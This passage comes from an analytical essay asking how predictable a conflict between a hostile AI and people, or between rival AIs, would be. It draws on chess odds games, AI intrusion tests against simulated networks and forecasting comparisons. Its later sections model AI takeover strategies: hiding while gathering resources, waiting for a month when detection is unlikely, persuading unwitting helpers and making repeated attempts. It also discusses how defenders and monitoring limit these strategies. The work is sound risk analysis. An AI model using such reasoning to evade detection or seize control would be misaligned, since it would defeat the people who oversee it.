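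The comparison with one worker is convincing, but the 30-second claim is much less so. In the earlier StarCraft example, a 30-second head start produced an economy about 12% larger, and a far better player might overcome that advantage. Hoel's argument therefore depends on how large the AI's starting disadvantage is.

That disadvantage may be smaller than Hoel assumed. One reader objected that people might hand over control to AI, and some people have begun to give AI systems money to manage. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a company founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. Such a result is surely exceptional, and anyone placing large bets eventually runs out of people to take the other side. Still, an AI that starts with little money may be able to earn more of it more easily than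 a chess player who starts without a queen can get one.

### Resources and tools

titotal accepted that intelligence is a great advantage but argued that some difference in resources will always be too large for it to overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they could attack it with the world's armed forces while it still relied on them for electricity and servers. titotal also suggested that people might win with the help of a less intelligent AI that they could control.

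Since then, the Leela odds bots have shown that skill can overcome a larger handicap than titotal's games against Stockfish suggested. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a similar underestimate, calculating that removing the queen would cut the rating of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, from about 3500 to about 1500. At blitz speeds, Leela without a queen is now roughly even with players rated between 2300 and 2400, about 800 points higher than that calculation suggested. A 2500-rated grandmaster should still beat Leela at those odds, so there is still a limit to the handicap skill can overcome.

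Barak and Edelman expected people to have powerful AI tools of their own, so the relevant contest would be between an independent AI and people with AI assistance. People now have such tools, and companies use them to defend networks. But the essay also includes a warning from chess, where teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. AI assistance also helps only if the assisting AI is loyal and good enough.

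Their doubts about training have held up less well. They noted that an AI rewarded only at the end of a long task may rarely get any reward to learn from. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6% of attempts will get through 100 steps. But AI systems can now work towards a goal for many hours without help, as the intrusion tests below show. Barak and Edelman would still count breaking into a network as a short-term goal, because it is easy to check whether it worked. These tests therefore don't refute their claim about long-range strategy.

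In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that power matters more than intelligence, and that people have always gained power by using tools. According to a summary in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, they also think that many tasks contain a lot of "irreducible error", or uncertainty that no amount of skill can remove. They therefore think AI is unlikely to become dramatically better than people at forecasting world events or at persuasion.

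### Choosing when and how to fight

Unlike a chess player, an AI might be able to choose when the contest starts. One of titotal's readers argued that a more intelligent side with fewer resources would hide while it found allies and gathered strength. A story in which the AI fights the whole world when the AI is weakest assumes that it chooses a worse strategy than a person would. Another reader added that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence.

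Suppose an AI would win 30% of the time if it attacked in an ordinary month, but 80% of the time in the one month out of ten when its opponents are distracted. Its chance of winning is 35% if it attacks in a random month, but rises to 80% if it can recognise a good month and wait for one.

Now suppose the AI's opponents have a 5% chance of discovering and stopping it in each month it waits. Its overall chance of success falls to 55%. If the monthly chance of discovery is 20%, its chance of success falls to 29%, and the AI would do better to attack at once. Waiting is therefore a large advantage only against opponents who are bad at detecting preparations.

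The stronger side can also reduce the noise by gathering information before it commits, and by choosing a dull plan that works in most circumstances over a brilliant one that needs everything to go right. It can start with attempts that would do it little harm if they failed, as Spain did with its expeditions to the Americas.

Defenders can do some of this too. They can keep backups, limit what any one AI can reach, and investigate failed attempts so that failure leaves the attacker worse off. The people who run an AI can also record what it does, test copies of it and switch it off, advantages that no general has had over an enemy. However, they may not know which system is hostile or whether a conflict has begun, while the attacker knows both.

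### Breaking into computer networks

The most direct test so far involves computer intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

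GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher than that.

The models began with network access but no login details, and had to obtain an administrator account's protected password data. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they devised experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, attacking 1,000 similar networks would cost about $168,000.

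Going from failing every attempt to succeeding in every attempt looks extremely chess-like. One reason such a jump can happen is that every step of an intrusion must work. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's earlier and easier test, which had 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If every step must work the first time, a model that gets each one right 96% of the time will complete 27% of its attempts. At 99% per step it will complete 72%, and at 99.9% it will complete 97%.

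An attacker can also retry a failed step if nobody notices. Suppose an intrusion needs 20 steps, the attacker can retry each one as often as necessary, and the attack ends if the defenders notice a failure. If an attempt works with probability p and the defenders notice a failure with probability q, the attacker gets through each step with probability p / (p + (1 − p)q). The chance of completing all 20 steps is then:

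| Chance that defenders notice a failure | Attacker whose attempts work 50% of the time | Attacker whose attempts work 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 38% | 90% |
| 20% | 3% | 64% |
| 100% | Almost 0% | 12% |

When nobody is watching, both attackers always succeed eventually, and the better one is only faster. Zero Energy was close to this situation because it had automated protection software but no security staff or AI to respond to an intrusion. The results show that the two models could find a way in, but not how often defenders would catch them.

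The models also had an easier start than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them imitate connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. OpenAI's misuse safeguards and some Windows protections were off, and the simulated network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions, so the improvement between models was real.

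The improvement is less abrupt across varied targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the same two generations on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". A model may always succeed against one network and always fail against another, so the average success rate rises more gradually with capability than the rate against either network.

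### When someone defends the network

An active defender can greatly reduce an attacker's success. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran AI attackers against simulated networks with and without an AI defender that could strengthen the machines and respond to intrusions. The attackers achieved between 41% and 100% of their objectives without a defender, and between 0% and 55% with one.

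On a military network, the attacker took all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an AI did. On a company network, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its previous speed. Several of the researchers work for security companies, which have an interest in showing that such defenders are useful.

The defender didn't always need to be as capable as the attacker. A small model called alias2-mini captured nothing when it attacked one set of test networks, but it defended them as well as the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did. This supports titotal's suggestion that people could use a weaker AI to stop a stronger one. Defending is often easier because a defender can close a known weakness without knowing how to exploit it. In one arrangement, the defender also had full control of every machine.

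The small model did badly on the company network, however. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, but the early warning helped very little because the model failed to replace compromised login details and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Human organisations have the same problem. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks by the US government's cybersecurity agency on two organisations. The agency's team got into both. The water facility quickly detected and isolated the intruders, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

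These tests suggest that intrusion is chess-like when the network doesn't change, because the attacker can keep trying until something works. A good defender makes the outcome less predictable and may even become the favourite. A test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy against an equally capable defender would show how much of its advantage remains, but nobody has published one yet.

### Forecasting the future

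A side that can foresee what its opponents and allies will do has an advantage in almost any conflict. Barak and Edelman, citing chaos, and Narayanan and Kapoor, citing irreducible error, both predict that AI will have trouble getting far ahead of people at this kind of foresight.

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best human forecasters with a team of ten AI systems, called bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

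| Period | Bots' score against the human team |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The people were still slightly ahead in summer 2026, but the difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points. In spring 2025 the bots' true score was probably between −29 and −11, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, so most of the gap has closed. Four of the ten people on the human team beat every individual bot in the summer, so the best individuals still have a small lead.

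In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked higher than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

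Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, working mostly alone and rarely updating their answers, although earlier experiments found that teams do better. An AI that sees market prices may just copy them. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

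The Metaculus comparison answers the first objection because its human forecasters are current. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus as evidence that people were still ahead "by a large margin", but that was no longer true by 2026. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. In August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, he judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the models were close.

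Matching the best human forecasters doesn't yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not get far ahead. *AI is not normal technology*, however, argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are failing. The next few seasons will be a clearer test, because the bots' scores should level off near those of the best forecasters if irreducible error is the main limit, and keep rising if the limit is further away.

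Even a small lead could matter when it applies to many decisions. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and a rival thinks it is 60%. A better forecaster can pay the rival 60 cents for a claim worth $1 if the event happens. As in poker, the better forecaster can still lose a single bet, and will lose 30% of them because nobody can remove that uncertainty, but after 100 independent bets they will be ahead about 98% of the time.

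### People against AI

There has been no direct test of an open struggle over territory, factories or political power between people and an AI. Its features give some indication of how predictable it would be:

| Feature | People against AI | AI against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | An accident or a chance discovery could expose the AI's plan | Accidents affect both sides, and a fault may affect every copy of a model |
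| Hidden information | People can test the AI but may misjudge its aims | Each side may hide its strength |
| Number of decisions | Very many, and the AI makes them faster | Very many at similar speeds |
| Irreversibility | Discovery could end an early attempt, and people might never recover control after losing it | A successful first strike could be final |
| Number of sides | People are divided but may have other AI systems | Rivals may combine against the strongest |
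| Starting resources | People have nearly all of them at first | Depends on who owns more computers, money and weapons |

At first, people would have a large advantage in resources. An AI that relied on its opponents for electricity would be in a worse position than a chess player without a queen. Because a single discovery could end its attempt, the result would depend heavily on whether somebody noticed in time, which makes the conflict more like poker. Cortés and Pizarro also began with few soldiers, but both found local allies and unprepared opponents, which an AI can't count on.

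An AI that starts at a disadvantage could catch up if nobody noticed it growing. If it started with a hundredth of its opponents' resources and doubled its own every three months, it would match them in about 20 months, assuming they didn't grow. It would also have time to learn how they respond. Once the AI had comparable resources, its advantages in speed and planning would matter much more, and the contest would become more chess-like.

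Speed matters more in a real conflict than in chess because nobody has to wait for a turn. One of titotal's readers noted that a fast AI could take a thousand actions for each human one. People can reduce this advantage by deciding some responses in advance, such as automatically disconnecting a computer that behaves suspiciously, but they can't plan responses to attacks they haven't imagined.

Persuasion could help an AI gain resources it doesn't control. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, noting how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But an adult can usually offer something in trade, and an AI would need to persuade only some people, who might not know what they were helping with.

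A poker-like contest could still be dangerous for people if they faced repeated attempts, as an empire might face one expedition after another. If an AI made 20 independent attempts to take control, each with only a 5% chance of permanent success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 64%. People could lower that figure by learning from each failed attempt, as KataGo's developers did with known attacks, but they would first have to survive the attempt and recognise it.

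### AI against AI

Two countries or companies might instead fight mainly through AI systems. If the systems are about equally good, neither side can be confident of winning, no matter how steep the win-probability curve is. The best chess engines would beat any person, but they often draw with each other.

A lead of one model generation could still be decisive against an opponent that doesn't improve. GPT-6 Astra broke into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol never breached. But if the defender gets an equally capable model at about the same time, much of that lead disappears. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to benefit from the same improvements, and cite an earlier study of competitions between AI agents that found no significant difference between attack and defence.

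Copies of a model also share its mistakes. Suppose a country uses 10,000 copies of one model to defend its networks, and each copy has a 1% chance of missing an attack. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 copies will miss the attack. If they come from a shared flaw, there is a 1% chance that every copy will miss it. An opponent that found such a flaw could win suddenly, even with a weaker model. A weaker program beat KataGo this way by exploiting its misjudgment of rings of stones. Using several different models would reduce the risk of a shared failure if they don't all have the same flaw.

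In a conflict among three or more AI systems, the strongest might become the main target, as in the three-way duel, unless its developers kept its strength secret. If the systems could settle the conflict in hours, people might have no time to form an alliance after it began, so any effective alliance would have to exist beforehand.
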